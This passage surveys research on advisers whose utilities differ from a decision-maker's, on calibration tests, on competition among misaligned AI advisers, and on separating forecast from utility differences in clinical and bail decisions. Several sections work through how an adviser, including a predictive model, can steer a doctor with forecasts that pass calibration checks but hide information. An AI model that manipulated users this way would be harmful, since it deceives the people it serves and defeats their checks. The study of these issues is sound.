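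The prosecutor can produce any mix of probabilities whose average is the prior. For example, producing 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40% gives an average of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best rule by plotting the adviser's payoff against the decision-maker's forecast. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for forecasts below 0.5 and 1 for forecasts of 0.5 or more. The lowest concave curve that never falls below this payoff rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3, the curve's height is 0.6, which is the highest conviction rate he can reach.

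The judge gains nothing because the incriminating result leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. She would do much better if she could bind herself to convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.75. The prosecutor could then incriminate only 10 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones, and the judge would be right about 90 of the 100. But she would have to acquit a defendant whose probability of guilt was 0.6, against her own judgement.

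Cheap talk becomes more informative as the parties' preferences become more similar. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer preferences can reduce communication when the adviser commits in advance to a rule for what to report. For example, a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal agrees with a fully informed judge about 70 of 100 defendants, while a prosecutor who always wants a conviction agrees with the judge about only 30. But the lawyer would reveal nothing, because the judge acquits everyone by default.

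### Steering through calibrated forecasts

Few advisers are legally required to report everything, but a track record can take the place of such a law. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who issues a forecast every period to a decision-maker who knows nothing about the process behind the outcomes. The decision-maker checks past forecasts against outcomes, takes the next forecast at face value if they are calibrated, and penalises the expert if they are not. If the penalty is high enough, an expert who knows the true probabilities can get the full payoff of Bayesian persuasion in the long run without any prior commitment.

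The expert can do this because forecasts can be calibrated without being as informative as possible. In one of Jain and Perchet's examples, tomorrow's weather is the same as today's with probability 0.8. An honest forecaster announces an 80 percent chance of rain after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry one. Another forecaster combines these into forecasts of 60 and 40 percent. Both pass the calibration test in a ten-day sample, but a forecaster who announces 100 and 0 percent fails. In general, an expert can pass by merging honest forecasts into their average, but not by making them more extreme.

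The adviser with a threshold of 0.5 can use this against the doctor. Suppose its private forecasts for three groups of 60 patients are 0.1, 0.35 and 0.75. It wants her to wait with the first two groups, but she treats patients with a forecast of 0.35, so it merges the first group with two thirds of the second.

| Private forecast | Patients | Announced as 0.2 | Announced as 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
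| 0.1 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Ill patients | 72 of 180 | 20 of 100 | 52 of 80 |

Both announced forecasts are exactly calibrated. At 0.2 the doctor is indifferent between treating and waiting, and if she waits in those cases, her total utility is 80 + 64 = 144, the same as if she had treated everyone without advice. With honest forecasts, she would have got 150, and the adviser would have got 114 by its own utilities instead of 120. The doctor's swap regret is zero. To detect the merging, she would have to know how fine the adviser's private forecasts are, which she cannot learn by comparing announcements with outcomes.

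The adviser in this example knows the true probabilities, but a predictive model has to learn from data. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* gives a method for this harder case. The method searches a set of candidate predictors for the random mixture that serves the adviser best while staying nearly decision calibrated for every user. The number of past cases it needs does not depend on how many different patient records are possible. With a single user, the adviser does about as well as one that knew the true probabilities and chose from the same predictors. The paper also describes benign uses, such as a government forecast that guides farmers towards a more diverse mix of crops.

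Real tests tolerate some error, which gives the adviser more freedom in what it reports. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) derive the best predictor for an adviser allowed a fixed amount of calibration error. When the adviser's payoff depends only on how the user responds to the forecast, its best forecasts are too high where the true probability is high, too low where it is low, and exact in between.

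Suppose the prosecutor is allowed an average calibration error of 0.05. He can then announce a 0.5 probability of guilt for 70 of the 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty. The judge convicts all 70 and is right about only 60 of the 100, ten fewer than if she had ignored him. Her loss of 0.1 per defendant is 2ε, the most that an error of ε = 0.05 can cause. An adviser that must be exactly calibrated can at worst withhold the benefit of its information, but one that is allowed some error can leave her worse off than if she had no advice.

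### Competition among misaligned advisers

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues ask whether a user, here the doctor, can do as well by consulting several advisers that don't share her utilities as by consulting one that does. Each adviser first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes its reply to anything she might say, much as a company fixes a model before releasing it. The doctor learns the rules, decides how to use the advisers, and then acts. The advisers all have the same findings, and she may have other findings. In a Nash equilibrium, no adviser could do better by changing its rule while the others kept theirs.

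The central condition is that a weighted average of the advisers' utilities comes close to the doctor's. There must be weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant s, such that

|Σ wᵢ · Uᵢ(a, y) + s − u(a, y)| ≤ κ for every action a and outcome y.

Here Uᵢ is the utility function of adviser i, u is the doctor's, and κ is the alignment error. For utilities like those in the running example, κ is zero exactly when the doctor's threshold lies between the advisers' lowest and highest thresholds. If the doctor's threshold is 0.2, advisers with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 give κ = 0, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Advisers at 0.4 and 0.5 give κ = 0.1, because both are more reluctant to treat than she is.

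The same is true of the medical models with a bonus of 0.1 for a sponsor's drug. If two companies make the only two available drugs and each sponsors a model, averaging the models' utilities gives each drug a bonus of 0.05, so κ is zero. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, κ is 0.025, because no model has a bonus for that option. With ten companies and ten drugs, still with the option of prescribing nothing, κ falls to 0.005.

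The simplest of the three results applies to a doctor who evaluates every adviser and then consults only the one whose rule gives her the highest expected utility. Let V be the expected utility she would get from an adviser that shared her utilities. In every equilibrium, her expected utility is at least V − 2κ.

1. Suppose she got less. Any adviser could then switch to the rule that a fully aligned adviser would use, and she would choose that adviser.
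2. In equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so each one's expected utility is at least as high in equilibrium as it would be after the switch.
3. The same is therefore true of the weighted average of their utilities.
4. That average is within κ of the doctor's utility, apart from the constant. So her own expected utility in equilibrium is at most 2κ below V, which contradicts the supposition.

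The other two results are for a doctor who talks to all the advisers.

| How the doctor uses the advisers | Further assumption | Guarantee in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults only the best one | None about the distribution of findings | V − 2κ |
| Talks to all and responds optimally | An aligned adviser could lead her to the best action given everyone's findings | The utility of pooling all findings, minus 2κ |
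| Talks to all, honestly reports her expected utilities, and chooses partly at random | The findings are substitutes | The utility of pooling all findings, minus 2κ and further error terms |

The second result needs its assumption because she must end up taking the same actions whichever adviser switches to the aligned rule. The assumption holds, for example, if an adviser can send her all its findings. The third result relaxes the assumption, but its error terms shrink very slowly. With two actions and κ = 0, the formula guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.3 only after more than 10²² rounds of conversation.

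### What competition requires

The advisers have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose utilities add up exactly to the judge's. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts by default. If each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, and the defence lawyer describes all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones as innocent. The judge, who acquits when guilt and innocence are equally likely, is then right in two thirds of cases, the same as if she convicted everyone. A prosecutor who knew the defence lawyer's plan would gain by exposing the guilty defendants described as innocent. In equilibrium, the judge learns enough to be right every time.

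The guarantee also requires the doctor to predict correctly how well she would do with each adviser. The advisers must reach a Nash equilibrium, which can be hard to compute. In such an equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing its strategy alone, but several might gain by changing together, so the guarantee does not cover advisers that coordinate. Collina and colleagues add that if future AI systems adapt from one conversation to the next instead of committing to a rule, cheap talk may describe them better.

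Whether κ is small is an empirical question. It could be small if every developer tries to match the doctor's utilities and makes random errors. If these errors are independent and average to zero, a large enough group of advisers satisfies the condition with equal weights. For two actions and two outcomes, the paper's formula requires 1,016 advisers for a 95 percent probability that κ ≤ 0.05. Errors that all the advisers share would not average out.

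Collina and colleagues tested how well weighted combinations fit on three datasets.

- For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 scenarios under a prompt that stood for the user. The advisers were the same model under 100 rephrasings of that prompt.
- For MovieLens, the user's utilities were average human ratings of films, and the advisers were 100 versions of a prompt asking a model to rate films as an ordinary viewer.
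- For OpinionQA, built from Pew Research surveys, the users were individual respondents and the advisers were nine language models. The published results cover four survey panels, with 50 respondents sampled from each.

They fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the squared error on the rest. With all 100 advisers, the best combination with non-negative weights had an error about 52 percent lower than the best single adviser's on ETHICS and about 75 percent lower on MovieLens. When the weights also had to sum to 1, the reductions were about 52 and 71 percent. A simple average did worse than the best single adviser on MovieLens. On OpinionQA, the best non-negative combination consistently beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

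These tests support the idea that a combination can be closer to a user than any of its members, but they do not measure κ. The theorems limit the largest difference over all actions and outcomes, while the tests measure an average squared difference, which can be small even if a few differences are large. The ETHICS advisers were also rephrasings of the user's own prompt, though results were similar when the prompts started from six different outlooks, such as a utilitarian's or a legal analyst's.

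A separate simulation used small tables of utilities to compute equilibria for a user who picks the best of up to six advisers. Her utility never fell below the theoretical guarantee and sometimes equalled it. In most cases, adding a second adviser improved her utility significantly.

### Advisers with the same bias

Adding advisers does not reduce κ if they are all biased in the same direction. Best and colleagues study such advisers when each knows something the others do not, so the decision-maker can't check one report against another. She can still gain from having the information divided among them.

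In a medical version of their example, two specialists each see one score, which is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. An operation is worth the sum of the two scores to the doctor and 3 more than that to each specialist, so both specialists would operate on everyone. If one specialist saw both scores, the doctor could learn nothing useful and her expected payoff would be 0. With the scores divided between the specialists, she can refuse if the reported sum is negative, operate if it is 0, and operate only one time in three if it is 1 or 2.

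A specialist who sees −1 and reports it gets an operation only if the other sees 1. This happens a third of the time and is worth 3 to the specialist, for an average of 1. Reporting 0 instead would get an operation worth 2 when the other sees 0, but when the other sees 1, the chance of the operation worth 3 would fall to one in three. The average is also (2 + 1)/3 = 1, so the specialist gains nothing by lying. The doctor expects 4/27, or about 0.15, compared with 0.44 if she knew both scores.

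The rule discourages exaggeration by having the doctor refuse some of the best operations. Best and colleagues show that when the same total information is split among a very large number of advisers, the best rule has her accept when the reports fall in a middle range and refuse when they are extremely favorable. She still does worse than she could with honest reports. She need not commit to such a rule if a mediator collects the reports privately and passes on only a recommendation, because following the recommendation is then in her interest.

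Mediators can't always make communication possible. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies parties who each have private information and take actions, such as competing firms that set prices. In their model, a mediator can't get firms to share anything informative about their private costs. It can get them to share something informative about demand only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. These results don't carry over directly to the doctor's adviser, because the adviser takes no action.

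## Telling a difference in forecast from a difference in utility

Suppose again that the adviser is honest. It puts a patient's chance of illness at 0.3 and recommends waiting, but the doctor treats. She may think the chance is higher than 0.3, perhaps because of something she found on examination. She may accept the forecast but have a lower threshold for treating. Or she may have made a mistake, such as misreading the adviser's number.

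If a clinician and her adviser disagree about treating a patient because their forecasts differ, they should compare their evidence. If their utilities differ, more evidence may not help, and she should ask for the adviser's forecast instead of its recommendation. But someone who only sees her treat the patient can't tell whether the forecasts or the utilities differed.

### What choices reveal

A doctor who maximises expected utility treats when her forecast p exceeds her threshold c. Her choice shows which is larger, but not the size of either. Applying any increasing function f to her threshold and all her forecasts would leave every choice unchanged, because f(p) exceeds f(c) exactly when p exceeds c.

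For example, let f multiply the odds of illness, p/(1 − p), by four. The table compares the doctor with a colleague whose numbers are derived from hers using this f.

| | Threshold | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's forecast | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Colleague's forecast | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| What both do | | Wait | Treat | Treat |

The colleague has the adviser's threshold and much gloomier forecasts, but treats the same patients as the doctor. Watching them respond to new tests would not reveal the difference either. By Bayes' rule, a test result multiplies the odds of illness by a factor that doesn't depend on what the odds were before. If a result triples the doctor's odds, it also triples the colleague's, so the colleague's odds are still four times hers. As long as they agree about how strong each piece of evidence is, they will keep making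 the same choices.

If 30 percent of patients like patient 2 are ill, the doctor's forecast is right and the colleague's is wrong. But someone who knows only what people chose and which patients were ill still can't tell whether a person forecasts accurately and has a threshold of 0.2, or overestimates the probability of illness and has a threshold of 0.5.

### Utilities that depend on the outcome

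The same problem arises with any number of actions and outcomes. Pick a positive number r(y) for each outcome. Multiply the probability of each outcome by r(y), divide by the total R = Σ p(y) · r(y) so that the new probabilities add up to 1, and divide every utility at that outcome by r(y). The expected utility of an action becomes

Σ [p(y) · r(y)/R] · [u(a, y)/r(y)] = (1/R) · Σ p(y) · u(a, y).

This divides the expected utility of every action by the same number, so the actions keep their order. The table applies the change to the doctor's forecast of 0.3, with r = 4 if the patient is ill and r = 1 if the patient is well.

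| | Probability of illness | Treat, ill | Wait, ill | Treat, well | Wait, well | Expected utility of treating | Expected utility of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| After the change | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The lower row describes someone who thinks the patient is probably ill but cares only a quarter as much about what happens in that case. This person and the doctor would make the same choice from any set of actions, so their choices can't distinguish them.

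Savage's 1954 theory derives both probabilities and utilities from choices. It avoids the problem by assuming that a result is worth the same in every state of the world. Robert Aumann questioned this assumption in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man can choose between receiving 100 dollars if she survives and receiving 100 dollars if a coin lands heads. Money would mean little to him if she died.

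Suppose the money would be worth a quarter of its usual value to him if she died. If he thinks her chance of survival is s, the bet on survival is worth s to him, and the bet on the coin is worth half of s + (1 − s)/4. He prefers to bet on her survival whenever s is above 0.2. An observer who assumed that the money was worth the same to him either way would conclude from this preference that he thought she would probably live. Paying people for accurate forecasts has the same weakness if the outcome changes what the payment is worth to them.

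### Asking for the forecast

The most direct remedy is to ask the doctor for her forecast as well as her choice. It also helps to ask what she would do for a patient whose chance of illness was known to be exactly 0.3, because that question takes her own forecast out of the decision. If the adviser's forecast is 0.3, its recommendation is to wait, and the doctor treats, her answers have these meanings:

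| Doctor's forecast | Her choice at a known probability of 0.3 | Reason for the override |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Treat | Different utilities |
| 0.6 | Wait | Different forecasts |
| 0.6 | Treat | Both differ, and the difference in utilities would have been enough |
| 0.3 | Wait | A mistake in choosing |

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) collected separate forecasts and choices from 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and marked the probability of each condition on a slider. Unless they had ruled the condition out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

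From these answers, the researchers estimated the odds at which each radiologist would switch to recommending follow-up. Those odds equal the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a missed condition, which is c/(1 − c) in the running example. For the two main conditions, the median odds were 0.489, equivalent to a threshold probability of 0.33. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.271 to 1.263, or thresholds of 0.21 to 0.56. Two radiologists from this group could therefore disagree about as often as the doctor and the adviser do, even with identical forecasts.

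The estimates assume that the radiologists acted on the probabilities they reported. If a radiologist marked 0.4 whenever she believed 0.2, her estimated threshold would be too high, and the relabelling problem would return. The choices were also hypothetical, and the bonus that some participants could earn rewarded accurate probabilities, not good decisions about follow-up.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

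Agarwal and colleagues also tested how the radiologists used a model's forecasts. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the patient's clinical history, some with the model's probabilities, and some with both. The model, CheXpert, dates from 2019, so the experiment is better evidence about how people combine forecasts than about what current models can do.

The model ranked patients more accurately than 78 percent of the radiologists. Accuracy here is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher forecast than one without it. Changing the forecasts without changing their order leaves this probability unchanged, so it measures the ability to tell patients apart, not calibration or utility.

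Seeing the model's forecasts nevertheless did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although their own forecasts moved towards the model's. The model's forecasts improved accuracy when the model was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the model was uncertain. Clinical history, which the model never saw, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent. The study measured error as distance from the consensus of five specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

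To explain the pattern, the researchers fitted the equation

log odds after seeing the model = b · (evidence from the model) + d · (radiologist's own log odds).

An ideal reasoner would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the model's forecast added to her own reading. The best-fitting values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Suppose a radiologist starts at 0.2 and the model gives her independent evidence that should multiply her odds by four. Her forecast should rise to 0.5, but the equation puts it at 0.30. At the median threshold of 0.33, she would not recommend follow-up.

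She would be making a forecasting error, and her utilities would be compatible with follow-up. An observer who mistakenly assumed that she had used the evidence correctly would infer a threshold of at least 0.5 and conclude that she minded false alarms at least as much as missed conditions.

The radiologists also treated the model's forecast as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients, and a shadow on the image has already raised a radiologist's forecast to 0.5. If the model usually gives 0.6 for such shadows, a forecast of 0.3 should lower hers. But if she compares 0.3 with the overall rate of 10 percent, she may take it as further evidence of illness and raise her forecast. In the 22.5 percent of assessments where this kind of error would move a radiologist's forecast in the wrong direction, seeing the model's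 forecast increased the average error by 0.042.

### Varying the stakes

Researchers can also change the stakes without changing a person's forecast. If they set the payments so that the threshold for treating is known, each choice shows whether p is above or below it. Someone who treats at a threshold of 0.2 and waits at 0.3 has a forecast between those numbers, if she cares only about the payment.

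In a clinic, a change in the stakes usually reveals less. Suppose a new version of the drug multiplies the burden of treatment by k. The doctor treats if p > kc, so her choices reveal only the ratio p/c. A doctor with p = 0.3 and c = 0.2 would stop treating once the burden had grown by half, and so would a doctor with p = 0.6 and c = 0.4. Telling them apart requires a probability that each doctor accepts as given, as in the question about a patient with a known probability of 0.3.

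Even a complete set of thresholds doesn't determine how large the stakes are. The ratio that Agarwal and colleagues estimated compares the harm of a false alarm with that of a missed condition, but doesn't give either in dollars. They needed a dollar amount to decide which cases justify about $10 of a radiologist's time, so they calculated the best division of labour for a range of values. For one condition, airspace opacity, the model should decide almost every case alone if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the model's forecast.

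### Doctors who see similar patients

If a hospital assigns patients to doctors more or less at random, each doctor sees a similar mix of patients, so differences in their decisions must come from the doctors. Researchers have often attributed such differences entirely to preferences. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, allow doctors to differ in skill as well.

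One pattern rules out an explanation based on thresholds alone. If two doctors had the same forecasts, the one with the lower threshold would treat everyone the other treated and some further patients. She could not miss more ill patients than the other did. Suppose each of two doctors sees 100 patients, of whom 20 are ill:

| | Patients treated | Ill patients treated | Ill patients missed | Well patients treated |
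|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 30 | 14 | 6 | 16 |
| Doctor B | 40 | 12 | 8 | 28 |

Doctor B treats more patients and still misses more illness, so her forecasts must be worse at separating the ill from the well. Chan and colleagues found this pattern in the US Veterans Health Administration, where radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. Differences in skill could explain about 40 percent of the variation in their decisions. In general, the method gives only bounds on each doctor's skill and preferences.

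Getting a single number for each requires a further assumption. Signal detection theory assumes that the evidence a doctor sees follows a normal curve for ill patients and another, equally wide, for well ones. If H is the share of ill patients she treats, F is the share of well patients she treats, and z turns a share into a number of standard deviations, then

discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F), and criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

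Doctor A has a d′ of 1.37 and a criterion of 0.16, while Doctor B has a d′ of 0.64 and a criterion of 0.07. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* applies the same kind of analysis to six examiners judging whether growths in a salivary gland were malignant. Their d′ ranged from 0.83 to 2.52. The two examiners who were worst at telling malignant growths from benign ones also had negative criteria, meaning they were more inclined to call a growth malignant.

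The criterion depends on how common a doctor thinks the illness is, as well as on her preferences. In this model, she treats when the evidence is at least β times as likely in an ill patient as in a well one, where ln β is d′ times the criterion. For doctor B, β is 1.04. If she knows that 20 percent of her patients are ill, her threshold is 0.21, close to doctor A's 0.24. The two then have nearly the same utilities, and doctor B treats more people mainly because she is less able to tell who is ill. But if she mistakenly believes that half her patients are ill, the same record implies a threshold of 0.51.

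### Outcomes that only one action reveals

These comparisons require knowing who was ill, but one of the actions often prevents anyone from finding out. If treatment cures the illness before anyone confirms it, the hospital learns only whether the untreated patients were ill. The doctor left those patients untreated because they seemed well, so they are not a random sample.

The same problem arises when judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, since nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) deals with it by using differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear. A stricter judge with similar defendants releases 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. An algorithm picks 10 of the lenient judge's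 90 to jail instead. If 6 of those 10 are among the 18 who failed to appear, that leaves 80 released defendants and 12 failures, compared with the stricter judge's 15.

This comparison uses only observed outcomes. It also removes one possible difference in utility, because the algorithm and the stricter judge both release 80 people. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in how many people she was willing to jail would have the same number of failures as the algorithm when both released 80. In simulations based on New York City records, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to about 25 percent without more jailing, or reduce jailing by up to about 42 percent without more crime.

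The judges may still have been pursuing aims that the algorithm left out. The main outcome in New York was failure to appear in court, but a judge might also care about violent crime or racial inequality. By her own utilities, she would be right to jail some defendants who were likely to appear, but this would look like poor forecasting if only missed court dates were counted. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes, and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined while also reducing racial disparities. Those aims are therefore unlikely to explain the judges' results. The check can't rule out an aim that nobody recorded, such as keeping a parent at home.

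Another finding of the bail study points to mistakes. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions, and the results suggested that judges treat noise as a signal. A judge's stable preferences would be part of her predictable pattern. If her departures from that pattern reflected useful private information, they should improve outcomes, not worsen them.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, gives assumptions under which a researcher can detect systematic mistakes without knowing the decision-maker's utilities, and derives a statistical test for them. The key assumption is that some facts about a case affect the forecast but have no direct effect on utility. If a blood test result is such a fact for the doctor, her threshold must be the same for patients with high and low results who are alike in every respect that directly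 affects her utility.

Now suppose that the hospital observes illness only in untreated patients and that the doctor and a colleague each see 100 comparable patients with each result.

1. Of her patients with a high result, the doctor leaves 30 untreated, and 12 of them are ill. If her forecasts are accurate, she has waited with patients whose average probability of illness is 0.4. Her threshold must be at least 0.4.
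2. Of her patients with a low result, she leaves 60 untreated, and 6 are ill. The illness rate among the 40 she treats is unknown.
3. The colleague leaves 90 of the patients with a low result untreated, and 9 are ill. Even if all 10 patients the colleague treats are ill, there are at most 19 ill patients in the 100.
4. Ignoring chance differences between the two groups, at most 13 of the 40 patients the doctor treats are ill, which is 32.5 percent. For treating them to be right, her threshold must be at most 0.325.

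No threshold meets both conditions, so the doctor is making systematic forecasting mistakes. This holds even if she has private information about each patient, because accurate forecasts would still average to the true rate in each group. She seems to give the blood test too little weight.

But if the test result could affect her utility directly, she could have one threshold for high results and another for low ones, and the contradiction would disappear. The researcher has to defend the assumption that the result has no direct effect on her utility, because the statistical test can't check it. When Rambachan applied the method to judges in New York City, it implied that at least 20 percent of them made systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct.

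### Showing a forecast or a recommendation

An experiment could separate the causes of overrides more cleanly by randomly varying what the adviser shows. Suppose one group of doctors sees "0.3", another sees "wait", and a third sees both, and every doctor knows that the adviser recommends treatment only above 0.5. The third group can infer the recommendation from the forecast, so seeing it gives them no new information. If they treat less often than the group that sees only the forecast, the recommendation must have influenced them in some other way.

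A doctor may fear blame for overruling the adviser if the patient suffers side effects. For a doctor with a threshold of 0.2, treating at a forecast of 0.3 is better than waiting by only 0.1. If she expects overruling the adviser to reduce her expected utility by more than that, she will wait. Her forecast is the same as before, but the recommendation has changed the utility of treating. Comparing only the groups that saw "0.3" and "wait" would not separate this effect from the loss of information, since a recommendation is also less precise than a forecast.

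Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists probabilities, so we can't tell from their results how much a recommendation would have changed the decisions. A language model can also present its reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares radiologists who received a list of possible diagnoses, radiologists who received the model's step-by-step reasoning, and a control group. Over 20 cases, the group that saw the reasoning tended to be the most accurate, among both newer and more experienced physicians and on both easy and difficult cases.

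Reasoning may help a radiologist notice something that she or the model has overlooked, and so bring their forecasts closer together. But diagnostic accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed illness as equally bad. A radiologist who accepted more false alarms to miss fewer illnesses could have a lower accuracy score and still make better decisions by her own utilities.

### Benchmarks for relying on advice

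Researchers often say people rely too much or too little on AI advice. To make such claims precise, Guo, Hullman, Hartline and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. They can then divide the gap between the ideal payoff and people's actual payoff according to where it arises.

The earlier calibrated forecast gives half the patients a probability of 0.1 and the rest 0.5. At a threshold of 0.2, it can raise the average payoff from 0.8 to 0.85. Two doctors with that threshold see these forecasts, and both still treat everybody.

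| | Forecasts she reports | Ideal payoff | Payoff from the best actions for her reports | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who misreads the forecast | 0.25 and 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Doctor who chooses the wrong action | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A drop between the third and fourth columns is a loss from misreading the forecast, and a drop between the fourth and fifth is a loss in choosing the action. Both doctors lose 0.05 and make identical choices. Training in how to use probabilities might help the doctor who reports 0.25, while the other might need only a reminder of the threshold.

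Guo and colleagues distinguish two mistakes people can make when choosing between their own judgement and an adviser's. They can follow the advice too often or too rarely, or they can follow it in the wrong cases. Suppose a doctor and an adviser disagree about 100 patients. The adviser is right 90 percent of the time in 50 cases and 30 percent of the time in the other 50, and the doctor could tell which kind of case she faces. She would do best to follow the adviser in the first 50 and her own judgement in the other 50, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 correct decisions.

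The doctor follows the adviser 70 times, in 40 of the cases where it is usually right and 30 where it is usually wrong. She gets 60 decisions right. Someone who had to follow it 70 times but picked the best cases would get 72 right. Of the 20 decisions she loses, 8 therefore come from relying on the adviser too often, and 12 from failing to see when it was right.

All these calculations assume that the researcher knows the utilities. In a laboratory, the researcher sets a payment rule and assumes that participants want to earn as much as possible. In a clinic, a researcher who assumes the wrong utilities can mistake a difference in utility for an error. The doctor in the table who reports 0.1 and treats anyway has chosen wrongly if her threshold is 0.2, but if it is 0.05, treating everybody is best by her own utilities.

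Counting correct decisions also assumes a particular utility function, in which both kinds of error are equally bad and the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the adviser recommends waiting for a group of patients and is right about 70 percent of them. By this measure, a doctor who always overrules the adviser relies on it far too little. But 30 percent of these patients are ill, so if her threshold is 0.2, she is right to treat them all. To tell whether she has made a mistake, the researcher must first estimate her threshold, for example from her choices at stated probabilities, and then use it to score her decisions.

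## Choosing an action when the forecast is shared and the utilities are not

Suppose the doctor has asked enough questions to know that she and the adviser both put a patient's chance of illness at 0.3, and that they disagree about treatment only because their utilities differ. She would treat the patient and the adviser would wait. Even if no further evidence is available, somebody has to choose. The doctor could leave the choice to the adviser, they could follow a rule that weighs both utility functions, or they could try to agree on what treatment should achieve.

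### Delegating to an adviser with the same utilities

A doctor who delegates a decision accepts whatever action the adviser chooses. If the adviser uses her utilities, she only has to consider whether to trust its forecasts. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) works out how much she must trust those forecasts before she would delegate every decision she could face.

Their answer is a condition called total trust. Let X be any quantity that depends on the facts, such as the utility of treating or the number of days a patient will spend in hospital. The doctor totally trusts the adviser if, for every X and every number t,

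E_doctor[X | E_adviser(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

A decision-maker totally trusts an adviser if, for any quantity X and threshold t, she would expect X to be at least t if she learned only that the adviser did. Dorst and colleagues prove that she is willing to delegate every decision to an adviser with her utilities if and only if she totally trusts it.

To see why she needs total trust, suppose it fails for some X and t, so that she would expect less than t from X on learning that the adviser expects at least t. If the choice were between X and a fixed payoff just below t, the adviser would take X whenever it expected at least t from X. She would prefer the fixed payoff in those cases, so she would not delegate this decision.

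Total trust is enough when the choice is between treating and waiting. Let X be the utility of treating minus the utility of waiting. The adviser treats when it expects X to be positive. If she totally trusts the adviser, she expects treating to be at least as good as waiting in those cases, and waiting to be at least as good in the others. The full proof covers any number of options.

Total trust does not require the doctor to adopt the adviser's numbers. Suppose half the patients in a clinic are ill and she can't tell which. The table gives her average utility with each of three possible advisers. All three use her utilities, and she knows how each one's forecasts relate to illness.

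| Forecast if ill | Forecast if well | Doctor decides alone | Adviser decides | Doctor hears the forecast and decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The second adviser is underconfident, since the doctor would be certain that the patient was ill on hearing it say 0.6. But letting it choose between treating and waiting would never leave her worse off than deciding alone, whatever her threshold. The third adviser is just as informative, but it treats the healthy patients and leaves the ill ones untreated, so she should use its forecasts without ever letting it decide.

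The last column is never lower than the one before it, even if the adviser has different utilities, because a doctor who knows the forecast can always copy what the adviser would have done. Delegation therefore makes sense mainly when she can't use the forecast herself, for example because there is no time or the adviser can do things she can't.

Few people would totally trust anyone about everything. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, you might trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

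### Delegating despite different utilities

Now suppose the adviser has its own utilities, which the doctor may not know exactly. She should delegate every decision to it only if it meets a condition from Herrmann and colleagues. The adviser must share the strict preferences she has after learning its beliefs and utilities. Whenever this condition fails, their proof constructs a decision she should make herself.

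1. Suppose that after learning the adviser's beliefs and utilities, she would strictly prefer action a, but the adviser would choose b.
2. Consider two plans. If the adviser has these beliefs and utilities, the first plan leads to a and the second to b. If it has any others, both plans lead to the same action.
3. An adviser with these beliefs and utilities would choose the second plan, so she would do better to choose the first plan herself.

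The proof assumes that such plans are among the decisions she might delegate, that the adviser is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, and that it might choose either option when indifferent.

The test for universal delegation is demanding because an adviser fails it with a single strict disagreement, however little is at stake. An adviser with a threshold of 0.201 fails because, at a forecast of 0.2005, the adviser would wait and the doctor, whose threshold is 0.2, would treat. She would lose only 0.0005 in expected utility by following the adviser. When the forecast is shared, her loss is never more than twice the utility gap, so an adviser who fails the test can still be a good choice for one kind of decision.

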